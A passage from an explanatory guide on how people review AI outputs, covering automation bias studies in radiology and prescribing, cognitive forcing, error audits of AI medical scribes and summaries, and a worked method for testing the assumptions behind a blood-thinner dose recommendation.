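In practice, the doctor's and the AI's mistakes are usually related, because a case that misleads the AI is often hard for people too. The doctor also needs some ability to answer the question. Answering first wastes time if the doctor does no better than a coin toss, because the AI will be right 90% of the time whether or not the doctor agrees with it.

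### How strongly wrong answers influence people

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reported the experiment mentioned earlier, in which radiologists rated mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a mammogram looks. When the supposed AI's suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from around 80% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists, 24.8% among moderately experienced ones and 45.5% among very experienced ones. A typical inexperienced radiologist correctly rated only two or three of the 12 mammograms with wrong suggestions. Inexperienced radiologists were also the most likely to follow a suggestion that was too high, which in practice could send a healthy woman for further tests.

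The simulated AI was wrong in 12 of 40 cases, so the experiment can't show how often a real product misleads radiologists. Radiologists who rarely see an error might also trust a real product more, so each error could have a stronger effect than in the experiment. The percentages compare right suggestions with wrong ones, rather than work with AI and work without it. Dratsch and colleagues also did not test different orders of presentation.

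AI can help radiologists on balance even if they follow some of its mistakes. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes the MASAI trial, in which researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women in Sweden to AI-supported screening or to standard reading by two radiologists. AI-supported screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard reading, and its reading workload was 44% lower.

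Some smaller experiments compare the same readers with and without AI. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for aneurysms in 20 brain scans. Inexperienced readers rated a scan as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without AI, but in only seven of 30 when the AI marked an aneurysm that wasn't there. Very experienced readers rated a scan as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings both with and without the false mark. With so few readers, this apparent resistance to the AI's errors may not hold up, and the most experienced radiologists in the mammography experiment were influenced by them.

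Wrong AI answers can affect what people look at as well as what they conclude. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports a study that tracked radiologists' eyes. When the AI had missed a cancer, the radiologists' median sensitivity, the share of cancers they detected, fell from 71% to 39%, and they looked at those cases less often and for less time. This is a reason to examine the evidence before seeing the AI's answer, since a look afterwards may be less thorough than it seems.

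### Experiments with language models

In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) gave 44 physicians in Pakistan six written cases to diagnose in 75 minutes. All had completed 20 hours of AI training, which included how to evaluate AI output critically. Half could consult ChatGPT-4o's unaltered recommendations. For the other half, the researchers put errors into three of the six recommendations. Physicians who didn't know which group each participant was in scored the participants' reasoning. Scores averaged 84.9% in the group with error-free recommendations and 73.3% in the group with flawed ones, a difference of 14.0 percentage points after adjustment. The participants' leading diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases in the first group and 76.1% in the second.

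These averages cover all six cases. If both groups of physicians did equally well on the three cases without errors, the raw gap of 11.6 points would be about 23 points on the three with errors. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who read a wrong recommendation was probably larger still.

The physicians could consult ChatGPT whenever they liked, so the trial doesn't show whether those who formed their own view first did better. It also had no group without AI, so it doesn't show how the physicians given flawed advice would have done on their own. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2026) reports a simulated study of 223 health professionals that did have a baseline. Wrong recommendations pushed accuracy significantly below that baseline, while correct ones made accurate decisions much more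 likely.

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave people seven short puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. In a well-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five. Participants could usually consult a chatbot based on GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, always with a short explanation.

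The first of the three experiments had 359 participants. Those without the chatbot got 45.8% of the puzzles right. Those with access to it got 71.0% right when its answer was correct and 31.5% when it was wrong. They consulted it on just over half of the puzzles, and followed its answer 79.8% of the time when they consulted it and it was wrong.

Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", meaning that people adopt an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. But the 79.8% overstates the chatbot's influence, because its wrong answers were the ones people tend to reach unaided. Participants without the chatbot got only 45.8% of the puzzles right. Accuracy fell to 31.5% when the chatbot was wrong, and this 14-point drop is a better measure of the harm. Because the chatbot was right about half the time, people with access to it did slightly better overall, at about 51%.

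The participants had no sense of when the chatbot had misled them. Their confidence averaged 77.0%, compared with 65.3% among people without the chatbot, and didn't fall significantly as they received more wrong answers. In another experiment, Shaw and Nave paid people 20 cents for each correct answer, entered them into a lottery and told them after each puzzle whether they were right. People who consulted the chatbot then rejected 42.3% of its wrong answers, up from 20.0%, but still accepted most of them. Reviewers in most jobs also don't find out right after each decision whether it was correct. None of the three experiments varied when people saw the chatbot's answer.

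Confidence may be a better guide when people have given their own answer first. In *Native Intelligence Emerges from Large-Scale Clinical Practice* (2025), doctors gave a preliminary answer, saw the predictions of an AI that reads retinal images, and could then revise their answer. Their confidence rose when the AI agreed with them and fell when it disagreed, so they had some warning of a possible mistake. But agreement can also reassure people who haven't looked again. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, radiology residents explained why they had revised their readings of mammograms after seeing an AI's. When they had changed their confidence but not their rating, the main reason was that they trusted the AI more than their own first judgment.

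### Making people think before they accept an answer

Cognitive forcing means interrupting a quick judgment at the moment of decision so that the person has to think. Doctors used it before AI, for example in checklists and diagnostic time-outs. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three versions with AI advice. In one, people answered first, then saw the AI's suggestion and could update their answer. In another, they saw the suggestion only if they clicked a button. In the third, they had to wait 30 seconds for it.

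The 199 participants, recruited online, looked at pictures of meals. They had to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and replace it with a low-carbohydrate one of similar flavour. A simulated AI was right 75% of the time. When it was wrong, it overlooked the main source of carbohydrates and suggested replacing something else. Some participants had no AI, and others saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately, sometimes with a note on how confident it was.

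The table shows how well people picked the ingredient to remove.

| | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Forcing cut over-reliance from 64% to 48% and more than tripled correct answers when the AI was wrong, though people still did much worse on those questions than people with no AI. Overall accuracy was practically the same with and without forcing, which suggests that forcing made people less accurate when the AI was right. A quarter of the questions had a wrong suggestion, which implies that accuracy on the others was about 72% without forcing and 67% with it. If those estimates are right, forcing improves overall accuracy only when the AI is wrong more than about a fifth of the time. This threshold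 is very rough, because the five-point loss is small enough to be chance. But it is a reason not to force people to think about every output of a system that is nearly always right, unless its rare errors are much more harmful than the mistakes people would make when it is right.

Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex (2.95 out of 5, compared with 2.64) but didn't find the task more difficult. They also trusted these designs slightly less and were slightly less keen to use them, but neither difference was statistically significant. The people who most liked and trusted the design they used tended to do worst when the AI was wrong. Dislike of the forcing designs was clearest among people who enjoy effortful thinking, although forcing helped them most. Their over-reliance fell from 77% to 57%, while the fall among other participants, from 50% to 37%, was not statistically significant.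 Buçinca and colleagues worry that forcing could therefore widen the gap between the two groups.

The experiment provides little evidence about order alone, because the results in the table pool all three forcing designs and the differences between the designs were not significant. A 2019 study by Green and Chen, which Buçinca and colleagues cite, provides more direct evidence. Participants made better decisions when they saw the AI's recommendation after deciding for themselves. Neither experiment involved professionals reviewing work in their own field.

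### The case against working first

The most obvious objection to forming a view first is that it takes time. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, students who used a language model took an average of 505 seconds per case, compared with 287 for those who didn't. Much of the extra time was presumably spent using the model, but anyone who works through a case before reading the AI's answer has to spend time on both. The students who used the model also had the right diagnosis among their top five in 91.2% of cases, compared with 47.1% for those who didn't.

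Suppose forming an independent view first adds two minutes to each of the 1,000 recommendations in the hospital department described earlier, where eight errors reach patients. That adds 2,000 minutes. If it prevents half of those eight errors, preventing each one takes 500 minutes, or more than eight hours. That time is well worth spending to prevent a serious bleed, but far too much for a typing error. The department could instead take this step only where the system is weakest. The system was wrong for 21% of patients with kidney disease, who make up 50 of the 1,000. Forming a view first for those 50 would take 100 minutes and cover about half of the system's errors. Buçinca and colleagues likewise suggest reserving forcing for the few cases where it is likely to improve the decision.

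Answering before seeing the AI's output can also entrench a wrong answer. In the retinal study, trainees changed 75.4% of their preliminary answers when the AI's top prediction disagreed with them, but experts changed only 42.6%. Of all the answers that participants kept, 19.5% were errors that the AI's suggestion would have corrected, and only 3.5% were cases where they rightly resisted a wrong suggestion. Keeping an answer therefore did harm more than five times as often as it helped, though the ratio would be smaller with a worse AI. Buçinca and colleagues also mention evidence that unsolicited advice can provoke resistance when it contradicts a person's first idea.

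*Augmentation or erosion?* describes a trial in which physicians with access to GPT-4 scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 74% for those without it and 92% for the model alone. The scores don't show why access helped so little. Physicians may have made too little use of the model's good advice, and they may also have asked it poor questions.

People who form a view before reading the AI's answer can still change it. In *Complementary Human-AI Clinical Reasoning in Ophthalmology* (2025), ophthalmologists wrote down their possible diagnoses and plans before reading the output of AMIE, a medical system based on Google's Gemini. When they revised their answers, they tended to rank the correct diagnosis higher. A ranked list may be easier to revise than a single verdict, because people can move an item up without admitting they were wrong.

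### Working first on a long document

All of these experiments involved short answers, such as a rating or a diagnosis. Writing a separate 30-page analysis to check an AI's version would cancel the time saved by using the AI. But in a few minutes, a reviewer can write down what the document should contain and which facts would rule out its main conclusion.

Suppose the blood thinner recommendation comes with a ten-page AI summary of the patient's record. Before opening it, the doctor lists the findings to expect, including a recent kidney test, the patient's current medicines and any bleeding in the past year. The doctor then lists anything that would rule out the standard dose, such as poor kidney function or a recent stomach bleed, and looks for it in the record itself. If the summary leaves out last month's bleed, the doctor now has a reason to notice an omission that could easily be missed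 without the list.

The list will differ in other professions. An engineer can start with a rough estimate. A floor of six metres by eight that carries five kilonewtons per square metre has a total load of 240 kilonewtons, or about 60 on each of four columns. If a long AI-written report gives six kilonewtons per column, the engineer will suspect a misplaced decimal point before reading any of the calculations. A lawyer with a 40-page memo can pick the one question on which the advice depends, such as whether the deadline for a claim has passed, and answer only that one independently.

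The reviewer should write the list down, because after reading a persuasive document people easily believe they expected its contents all along. The list should be provisional, with ranges and alternatives where possible, so that the reviewer has less to defend. Any mismatch is a reason to go back to the evidence, since either the list or the document could be wrong.

Some medical educators already recommend something similar. Liu and colleagues describe DEFT-AI, a supervision model in which trainees state their own diagnostic reasoning before they look at the AI's recommendations. *Augmentation or erosion?* proposes that clinicians form hypotheses first, treat the AI's output as one piece of evidence and verify any disagreement. The experiments above support these proposals only indirectly, because none tested a list of expectations on a long document.

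Lijo's example shows roughly how useful a list would have to be. If the list takes five minutes and an escaped error wastes ten hours, it saves as much time as it takes if it exposes one additional error in about every 118 drafts. The reviewer who could find only 60% of errors, however long they looked, was unable to find an error in 2% of drafts, so the list would have to expose a little over two fifths of those errors. That is plausible if they are mostly omissions that the reviewer would recognise once reminded to look for them, but much less plausible if the reviewer doesn't know the subject. In that case, someone who does should write the list.

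## Checking what the output says against its sources

After writing down what to expect, the reviewer compares the AI's output with its sources, such as a patient's record, the recording of a consultation or a company's accounts. The reviewer has to check whether the sources support each claim in the output, and also go through the sources to find what the AI left out.

### Starting from the output

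The reviewer first splits the output into claims that can be right or wrong independently. Suppose an AI summary contains the sentence "Cardiology saw her in March for severe aortic stenosis and raised her metoprolol to 50 mg because of breathlessness." Besides the diagnosis, the sentence contains seven other claims: the department, the month, the severity, the drug, the dose, the direction of the change and the reason for it. A reviewer who searches the record for "aortic stenosis", finds it and moves on hasn't checked any of these seven.

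The reviewer then looks for each claim in the sources and marks it as supported, contradicted or not found. A claim that isn't in the sources may still be true, but the reviewer shouldn't rely on it without asking someone who knows.

Aortic stenosis is a narrowing of the valve through which blood leaves the heart, and its severity helps decide whether a patient needs a new valve. *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* (Kahl, Frieden and colleagues, 2026) describes a real AI summary that got the severity wrong. According to the article's text, the AI put "severe" where the record had "moderate". But the physician wrote, in a comment the article reprints, that the cardiology assessment had "severe" and the summary had "moderate". The physician was comparing the summary with the record, so the comment is probably right and the article's text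 is probably wrong. A false "severe" could lead to tests and treatment the patient doesn't need, while a false "moderate" could delay an operation.

The reviewer should check the word against the cardiologist's assessment, not another summary. If two notes disagree, the ultrasound report behind them can often settle which is right, because cardiologists usually call the stenosis severe when blood passes through the valve at four metres per second or more. The physician's comment also mentions that the cardiologist had reviewed earlier ultrasound reports, which were missing from the summary, and a reviewer who only corrected the severity would not have found this omission.

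Other small details in a sentence can be wrong even when its subject is right. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) collected hundreds of errors by AI scribes, products that listen to a consultation and draft the doctor's note. The table gives some of these errors.

| Detail to compare | In the consultation | In the AI's note |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity | Up to two 500 mg paracetamol tablets four times a day | 500 mg up to four times a day |
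| Negation | Inflamed knees, with swelling and redness | Patient denies swelling and redness |
| Attribution | Cancer in the patient's maternal grandmother | Cancer in the patient's mother |
| Date | Pain that started "yesterday" | Pain that started on August 9, 2026 |
| Status | An ECG that reception still has to book | An ECG performed that day |
| Final decision | A thumb splint, which the doctor at once replaced with a wrist brace | Thumb splint applied |

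If the AI knows when the consultation took place, an exact date it works out may be correct, but a reader can't tell that the AI worked it out. The reasons given for clinical decisions also need checking. In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, Shemtob, Nouri and colleagues (2025) describe a summary stating that doctors had raised a patient's diabetes medication "due to worsening control". According to the record, they raised it because the patient tolerated the lower dose, and the blood test that measures control hadn't been done yet.

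An output that cites research takes longer to check. In *Can Physicians Still Verify AI?* (2026), the emergency physician Sam Ashoo divides the work into three steps. The reviewer first checks that the cited studies exist and contain what the AI attributes to them. The second step is to check that the AI has interpreted the studies properly, including their limitations, and the third is to check that the conclusion follows from all of them together. The first step takes minutes and catches invented court citations. The other two require someone who understands the field, and Ashoo asks what the AI has saved a physician who must still read and weigh all the studies.

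### Starting from the source

Checking every claim in an output can't reveal what the output leaves out. To find omissions, the reviewer has to list the important facts in the source and look for each one in the output. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper to their study of scribes, reports that AI checkers found more missing facts this way than when they simply looked for anything missing. The paper didn't test the procedure on people, but they face the same difficulty.

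Ten physicians who tried out an AI summary tool complained most often about missing information. Kahl and colleagues studied the tool, which used GPT-4 to summarise notes in patients' records at UC San Diego Health. In August and September 2024, the physicians commented on 147 summaries. Two reviewers sorted the comments by theme and counted 71 instances of praise, 46 of missing information, 20 of confusing information and five of invented or wrong information. One summary left out a patient's assessment for a kidney transplant, even though one of the source notes mentioned the assessment.

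These are counts of comments, not error rates. The physicians chose what to comment on and could report missing content only if they noticed it, so 46 may well be too low. Some also rated a summary positively but criticised it in the comment, which is a reason not to judge such a tool by its ratings alone.

Some content was missing because the AI never read it. The tool could handle only 8,192 tokens (words or parts of words), including its answer, and one physician complained that it had covered just two notes. Current models can read far more, but a tool may still leave out whole categories of documents. This one read only discharge summaries and physicians' notes from the emergency department and outpatient clinics, so it would have missed the penicillin allergy in the earlier example, which appeared only in a nurse's note. A reviewer should find out which documents the AI read before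 looking for gaps in its output.

Reading the whole source can cancel the time saved by using the AI. Clinicians in the study by Shemtob and colleagues took a median of seven minutes and eight seconds to read a simulated record of ten consultations, while a standard British GP appointment lasts ten minutes. The reviewer can save time by searching the source only for the facts on the list they wrote beforehand, but they may miss relevant facts that aren't on it. When a mistake could do serious harm, somebody should also read at least the recent notes in full.

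Experts often disagree about what a summary is missing, because any summary has to leave things out. In *OmitEHR* (2026), two clinicians reviewed 250 possible omissions that an AI had flagged in 25 summaries of hospital stays. At least one clinician considered 141 of them clinically meaningful, but both considered only 71 meaningful. Kahl and colleagues point out that emergency and primary care physicians need different facts from the same record. A reviewer therefore can't judge whether a summary is complete without knowing which decision it is for.

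People leave things out too. Shemtob and colleagues had GPT-4 and clinicians summarise the same 70 simulated records in about 100 words each. Other clinicians, who weren't told who wrote which, rated GPT-4's summaries as less likely to omit important information. They preferred the clinicians' summaries overall, scoring them 7.39 out of ten against 7.00 for GPT-4's, partly because GPT-4's included more information they considered superfluous. The records were much shorter than many real ones, so the result may not hold for a patient with decades of notes. Still, a doctor who finds a gap in an AI summary shouldn't assume that a colleague's would have been complete.

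A reviewer can overlook an omission when the missing fact appears elsewhere in the document. In the notes that Fox and colleagues used for their companion paper, 32% of the facts they mapped appeared in more than one place. If an AI leaves a finding out of the examination section but mentions it in the diagnosis, the note still reads normally. The reviewer may consider the finding covered, but a colleague who reads only the examination section will miss it.

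### What an audit of three AI scribes found

Published error rates for AI-written medical notes vary widely. Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, cite rates for missing content from 3–4% up to 47%, and for unsupported claims from 1–2% up to 42%. Much of the difference arises because the low figures come from a study that counted sentences and the high ones from a study that counted whole summaries. The sentence-level study found invented content in 1.47% of 12,999 sentences, which came from 450 notes averaging about 29 sentences each. If such errors were spread randomly across the sentences, about 35% of the notes would contain at least one.

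An audit by Fox and colleagues found that the standard reviewers apply matters even more. They ran 142 consultations through three commercial scribes, which produced 565 notes. The consultations included 57 recordings of British GPs with actors as patients, 45 outpatient visits from a US collection and 40 scenarios written by the researchers. An AI model searched every note 12 times, 11 of them for a particular kind of error, and flagged 13,678 possible errors. It rated 5,898 of these as important enough to review. Two AI models then compared each one with the full note and transcript, with instructions to reject it if they could justify doing so. A third model decided when they disagreed. After this review, 618 of the 5,898 suspected errors remained, about one in ten.

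At least one of the 618 findings appeared in 31.3% of the notes. The shares for the three products were 21.3%, 40.4% and 42.3%, but this isn't a fair ranking because the products received the consultations in different ways. None of the products had access to a patient record, which would have supplied names and dates. Excluding invented identities and dates, the overall share falls to 24.8%. Several searches could find the same error, so the researchers estimate that the 618 findings represent about 265 distinct errors.

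Of the 618 errors, 33.5% were wrong statements, 29.3% were additions, 23.1% were missing content and 7.4% were irrelevant or in the wrong place. The rest didn't fit the classification scheme. In earlier audits by human reviewers, missing content made up between 54% and 86% of errors. The strict review explains much of this gap, because it rejected some kinds of suspected error far more often than others.

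| Suspected error | Reviewed | Survived | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong dose or measurement | 115 | 37 | 32.2% |
| Invented content | 395 | 97 | 24.6% |
| Wrong person or source | 135 | 28 | 20.7% |
| Wrong or invented timing | 366 | 39 | 10.7% |
| Missing content | 1,284 | 78 | 6.1% |
| Plan or possibility written as done or definite | 552 | 25 | 4.5% |

A wrong dose is hard to defend because it either matches the transcript or doesn't, but it is much easier to argue that a missing fact didn't need to be in the note. When an AI model classified a sample of 40 rejected omissions, 65% had been rejected because the fact seemed unimportant or unnecessary in that kind of note, and another 25% because it appeared elsewhere in the note. If omissions had been rejected only as often as invented content, they would have been the largest category.

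Most of the rejected suspicions had some basis. The researchers had one of the reviewing models rejudge all 1,295 suspected errors that had gone to review from a sample of 115 notes, this time keeping anything a reasonable reviewer would want corrected before the note entered the record. The model kept 79.0% of them, compared with 9.3% under the strict instruction, and the share of notes with at least one error rose from 27.8% to 96.5%. Two clinicians judged 13 rejected suspicions that the strict reviewers had rated as important, without knowing that these had been rejected, and considered all 13 genuine. However, they accepted 45 of the 46 items they saw, so they may simply have been inclined to agree with whatever they were asked to check.

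Almost any AI note therefore contains something a careful reader would change, and a doctor who aims for a perfect note will spend a lot of time on trivial changes. Fox and colleagues suggest looking first at allergies and medicines, which made up the largest group of errors, with 111 findings. In one consultation about chest pain, the patient's answer to the allergy question was inaudible and the note recorded an aspirin allergy, which could lead a doctor to withhold aspirin during a heart attack. Doctors should also check that the note has the right patient, that it includes the diagnosis they gave, that any examination it describes took place, and that it doesn't present plans as completed. On ten consultations with no physical examination, two of the products wrote up the patient's history as examination findings.

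### Whether people notice the errors

The audit didn't test whether doctors would have caught these errors before signing. Other evidence on human review is mixed. *For the record*, a review of voice technology in dentistry and wider healthcare, reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in speech recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. Speech recognition tends to replace words with similar-sounding ones, so its errors are often obvious even without the recording, whereas a language model's errors usually read smoothly. Ashoo describes a 2026 study in which junior clinicians detected only 15.8% of the false statements in medical information from GPT-4o, and did no better when the stakes were higher.

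In a simulation by Biro and colleagues (2025), 20 primary care physicians reviewed 18 AI-drafted replies to patients' messages, four of which contained errors. According to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*, one draft misspelled the name of a medicine and another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination. A third missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth gave generic advice about stomach viruses for a child with signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes.

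PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that at least 13 of 20 physicians missed each of the four errors in AI-generated drafts, and that they missed two thirds of the errors on average. Only one physician corrected all four. Yet 90% of the physicians considered the drafts trustworthy, and 75% considered them safe to use. Between 35% and 45% sent each faulty draft unedited. Since at least 65% missed each error, at least 20% must have edited the draft but left the error in. A hospital that counts edits as evidence of careful review would be misled.

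All the physicians worked from AI drafts, so the simulation can't show how many would have made the same mistakes on their own. Four errors are also too few to show which kinds people miss most. Biro and Ratwani, in *Research Explores the Value of Rapid Testing of AI in Healthcare*, write that missing content can be harder to spot than incorrect content, and other researchers agree. But according to Fox and colleagues, the physicians in this simulation caught omissions about as often as factual errors. The messages were short, and a physician could tell from general medical knowledge that a warning was missing. When the source is a long record, the reviewer first has to find the missing fact in it. In a preliminary study by Bedi and colleagues, which covered 75 reviews of AI summaries, clinicians found only 50.4% of the missing content without help from an AI tool.

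### Opening the source without seeing the error

None of these studies shows whether people missed errors because they didn't look at the evidence or because they looked and didn't notice. In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, David Lyell and colleagues recorded both whether people looked and whether they caught the error. They had 120 Australian medical students in the last two years of their degree prescribe medicines for nine simulated patients each. Every patient's list included one medicine that was clearly unsafe for them, which the students had to leave out. The students could look up any medicine in a standard drug reference built into the software.

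For three patients, the software correctly warned about the unsafe medicine. For another three, it missed the unsafe medicine and falsely warned about a safe one. For the remaining three, it was switched off. Lyell and colleagues told the students that the warnings were highly accurate but occasionally wrong, and to always check them against the drug reference.

| | No warnings | Correct warnings | Wrong warnings |
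|---|---|---|---|
| Prescribed the unsafe medicine (omission error) | 49.1% | 8.3% | 77.8% |
| Left out a safe medicine (commission error) | 7.4% | 5.3% | 64.3% |

Correct warnings helped a great deal, but the students did much worse with wrong warnings than with none. Neither interruptions nor longer lists of medicines made a significant difference. The software was wrong for half of the patients for whom it was switched on, far more often than any hospital would accept. Doctors also have more experience than these students, though most of the physicians in Biro's simulation missed errors too.

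A later analysis, *Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors* (2019), used the software's log of which references the students opened and for how long. Such a log is better evidence of how carefully clinicians check than their own reports. The analysis excluded cases in which the students had been interrupted. Although told to double-check, students opened no reference in more than a third of cases, and 11 of the 120 never opened one. Significantly fewer opened the reference for the unsafe medicine when the software gave wrong warnings than when it was switched off. Students who opened at least one reference spent 34% of their time reading references when they had no warnings, 26.6% with wrong warnings and 18.2% with correct ones.

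Opening the right reference helped, but many students who did so still made the wrong decision. Among students who opened the reference for the unsafe medicine, 35% of those with no warnings still prescribed it, as did 46% of those with wrong warnings. Among those who looked up the safe medicine that a false warning had flagged, 45.9% left it out, although the reference contradicted the warning.

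Human factors researchers call this "looking but not seeing", or inattentional blindness. People can miss something in plain sight because their attention is on something else. A student who opens the page on a medicine to check the dose may find it correct and close the page without taking in the warning about kidney disease two paragraphs below. The students may also have read the warning without realising that it applied to their patient. Automation can't be the whole explanation, since a third of those who opened the right page missed the error even with the software switched off.

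Overload doesn't seem to explain the missed errors either. Another analysis of the same experiment found that students who missed errors had a significantly lower cognitive load than those who didn't. This conflicts with Lyell and Coiera's view, described earlier, that automation bias comes from high cognitive load, and suggests that the students who missed errors were making less effort. Those who avoided omission errors spent slightly more of their time in the references, 28.4% compared with 24.7%. Students typically spent two minutes and 45 seconds on a patient with a short list of medicines, so the difference for such a patient is only about six seconds. Reading time probably mattered less than what the students did while reading.

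A rule that only requires reviewers to open the source would therefore let many errors through. If every student had been made to open the right reference, and the added readers had noticed the error as often as those who chose to open it, the share who missed the error with wrong warnings would have fallen from about 77% to 46%. The real improvement might be smaller, because the students who chose to open the reference may have been more careful or already suspicious.

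A better rule would require reviewers to write down what they found and whether it matches the output. Bainbridge observed that people can keep a log without noticing what the numbers are, so writing down a number isn't enough. For the blood thinner, the entry might read "kidney function 28, standard dose needs above 50, doesn't match". A colleague could recheck that comparison in seconds, which a log of opened pages doesn't allow. Lyell and colleagues didn't test such a rule. It would take too long to apply to every claim in a long document, so reviewers should keep it for claims that could change the decision.

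## Checking what the output assumes and whether it fits the case

An output can match its sources word for word and still be wrong for the case. Suppose the blood thinner system gives three reasons for the standard dose. The patient has atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can cause strokes. Her estimated kidney function is 52 millilitres per minute, and the guideline recommends the standard dose for anyone above 50. The doctor checks all three statements and finds them true. But the kidney test is eight months old, and her kidney function may have fallen since then, so the standard dose could now harm her.

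True statements can also answer the wrong question. A system may calculate the right dose of a blood thinner when the doctor is deciding whether a woman who had a stomach bleed last month should take one at all. A legal memo may give the correct deadline for appealing a judgment when the client needs the different deadline for asking the same court to reconsider it.

Sometimes an output fits the typical case but not the one under review. *The Competence Shadow* (Siddique, 2026), a paper on AI in safety engineering, gives the example of a robot whose arm moves unexpectedly. The hazard is minor in a supervised factory cell, serious in a rehabilitation clinic and critical in the home of someone with dementia, who may not react to a warning signal. An AI-written analysis that rates the hazard as minor could describe the robot correctly but assume the wrong setting.

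An output can also leave out the best option. A report may correctly show that repairing a bridge costs less than replacing it, but it won't help a council whose best option is to keep heavy lorries off the bridge.

### Assumptions that nobody wrote down

Fluent writing makes unstated assumptions easy to overlook. Suppose a ship's captain reads in an AI summary that another vessel is four nautical miles away, is travelling at 20 knots and will arrive in 12 minutes. The arithmetic is right, but the arrival time holds only if the vessel is heading straight for the ship and keeps its speed. If the summary had included the words "if it holds its course", the captain would have known to watch for a change of course.

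In *LLM Forensic Evaluation*, a paper for a 2026 AAAI symposium, Nias, Aryal and colleagues examined 240 language model responses to requests for decision support, such as whether to engage an adversary's ship or withdraw. Three to five people rated each response on five-point scales. The researchers averaged the ratings for plausibility, helpfulness to understanding and usefulness for action into a score for surface quality, and compared it with a rating of how clearly the response stated its sources, assumptions or other basis.

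About 35 of the responses (14.6%) had high surface quality but gave little indication of what they were based on. The three surface ratings averaged between 3.4 and 4.2, while the rating for stating the basis averaged about 2.4. Responses with higher surface quality tended to state their basis more clearly, but the correlation was only 0.54.

The raters judged how a response would come across to a decision-maker, not whether it was correct, and nobody acted on the responses. The study therefore shows that polished responses can leave their assumptions unstated, but not that this misled anyone. The raters also agreed very little about how clearly a response stated its basis (0.13, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), so a reviewer shouldn't rely on a general impression that a response states its assumptions.

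### Finding the assumption that matters most

No reviewer can list every assumption behind an output. The blood thinner recommendation depends on the laboratory not having mixed up two samples, for example, but the doctor has no particular reason to suspect that. What matters is which assumptions could change the decision. One way to find them is this:

1. Write down the question the output answers and compare it with the question to be decided.
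2. List the inputs the output used, with their dates, and the relevant facts that only the reviewer knows.
3. Work out how wrong each input would have to be to change the conclusion.
4. Start by testing the input that is most likely to be wrong by that much.

This is a practical suggestion rather than a tested method. In the blood thinner example, suppose the doctor has already decided that the patient needs the drug, so the system has answered the right question. It used her age, her weight and her level of creatinine, a waste product that builds up in the blood when the kidneys work poorly. It estimated her kidney function with the Cockcroft–Gault formula, which for women is

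kidney function = (140 − age) × weight × 0.85 / (72 × creatinine)

For an 81-year-old woman who weighs 60 kg and has a creatinine level of 0.8 milligrams per decilitre, estimated kidney function is 59 × 60 × 0.85 / (72 × 0.8), or about 52. The doctor can then work out how far each input would have to change, with the others held constant, for the estimate to fall below 50.

| Input | Value the system used | The standard dose is wrong if | Could it be wrong by that much? |
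|---|---|---|---|
| Creatinine | 0.8, eight months ago | it is 0.84 or higher | Easily, if her kidneys have got worse |
| Weight | 60 kg, eight months ago | it is 57 kg or lower | Yes, if she has been ill |
| Age | 81 | she is 84 or older | Only if her date of birth is wrong |

A 5% rise in creatinine would change the dose, and creatinine can normally vary that much between two tests. The doctor also knows that the patient has been vomiting for several days and taking ibuprofen from a pharmacy for her back, neither of which is in the record. Both can damage the kidneys, so the doctor checks the creatinine assumption first.

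A search turns up a result from another clinic, taken two days ago, which the system never received. Her creatinine is now 1.5, which puts her kidney function at about 28, so the doctor doesn't sign the order. The formula also assumes that her creatinine has been steady. If her kidneys are failing quickly, her creatinine will lag behind the decline, and her true kidney function may be even lower than 28. The doctor therefore repeats the test before deciding on a treatment. Without a recent result, the doctor would have had to order a test.

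The system used the numbers it had correctly, so comparing its output with those numbers would have revealed nothing. The old test would also have misled a doctor deciding how long to check, because it put the patient among those with healthy kidneys, whose recommendations deserved less than a minute in the earlier calculation. It helps to check the date of the test before using it to sort patients.

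Staff often know things about a patient that an AI can't find in the record. In *The fifth vital sign?*, Romero-Brufau, Gaines and colleagues (2019) had nurses in four hospital units rate their worry about each patient at the start of a shift. Across 31,159 patient-shifts, these ratings predicted which patients would deteriorate within 24 hours. The study supports writing down such worries, though it doesn't show how often they should outweigh an AI's prediction. Nurses also want to know what an AI's alert is based on. In *Perception of AI Symptom Models in Oncology Nursing*, one nurse asked for the reason behind an alert, the patient's earlier trend and how it related to "what's going on with the specific patient".

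Some assumptions are the same for every patient, so having each doctor test them would waste time. For example, a hospital in Europe may report creatinine in micromoles per litre while the system expects milligrams per decilitre. *Safety and Precision AI for a Modern Digital Health System* suggests that organisations validate an AI tool in their own environment before buying it. The reviewer then has to check only the assumptions that vary from patient to patient, such as whether a test is recent.

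### Brittle systems and the pilots who used one

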